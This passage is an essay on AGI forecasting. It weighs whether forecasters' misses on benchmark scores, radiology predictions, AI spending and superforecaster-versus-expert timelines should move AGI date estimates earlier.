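A forecaster's record on benchmark scores may not show how well they can forecast AGI. Naam argues that benchmarks leave out the mess of real work. Companies also have good reason to train for well-known benchmarks, so a forecaster who underestimated the scores may only have underestimated how hard companies would try to raise them. Entrepreneur Middle East's *State of AI 2026 Report* (2026) gives AI's score on SWE-bench Verified as 96%, but when METR asked software maintainers to review AI fixes that had passed the benchmark, they would have rejected about half.

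In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. AI has since become useful for part of the job. In a Swedish trial of over 100,000 women, screening with AI support detected 80.5% of breast cancers, compared with 73.8% when two radiologists read the scans without it. But the number of American radiologists grew by 17% between 2014 and 2023. A forecaster could have underestimated how well AI would read scans and still been right that it wouldn't replace radiologists.

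Epoch AI points out that a person may also give a late AGI date because she doubts that benchmarks measure progress towards AGI. High scores then give her little reason to change her date. The researchers in AI Impacts' survey also seem to have separated particular achievements from AGI. Their median date for solving a famous mathematical problem was 2054, 12 years after their median of 2042 for machines outdoing people at every task. They evidently did not think such a proof had to come first, so a proof that arrives 28 years early doesn't bring the 2042 date forward by nearly as much.

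The forecasters also underestimated how fast customers' spending and the share of work done with AI's help would grow. The objection about benchmarks doesn't apply to these measures, because neither is a test that a company can train for. When a group underestimates such different measures, that is some reason to move its AGI date earlier, by at least a few years.

Superforecasters may already have made that correction themselves. In 2022 they were more pessimistic about AI than experts were. By spring 2026 they expected the eight-hour horizon in 2028 and AGI in 2047, respectively two and three years earlier than LEAP's experts did. Between summer 2025 and that spring, they had also raised their estimate of AI's impact by 2040 about twice as much as the experts had. Someone who now moves the 2047 date earlier because of the olympiad may therefore be correcting the same mistake a second time.

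In the 2022 tournament, people's accuracy on the settled questions also had almost no correlation with their views on long-run risks. Those risks are a different subject from AGI dates, but one question did concern AGI itself, asking whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that it exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. If he does, the result will favour the experts by a factor of nine, but if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by a factor of only about 1.09 (0.99/0.91).
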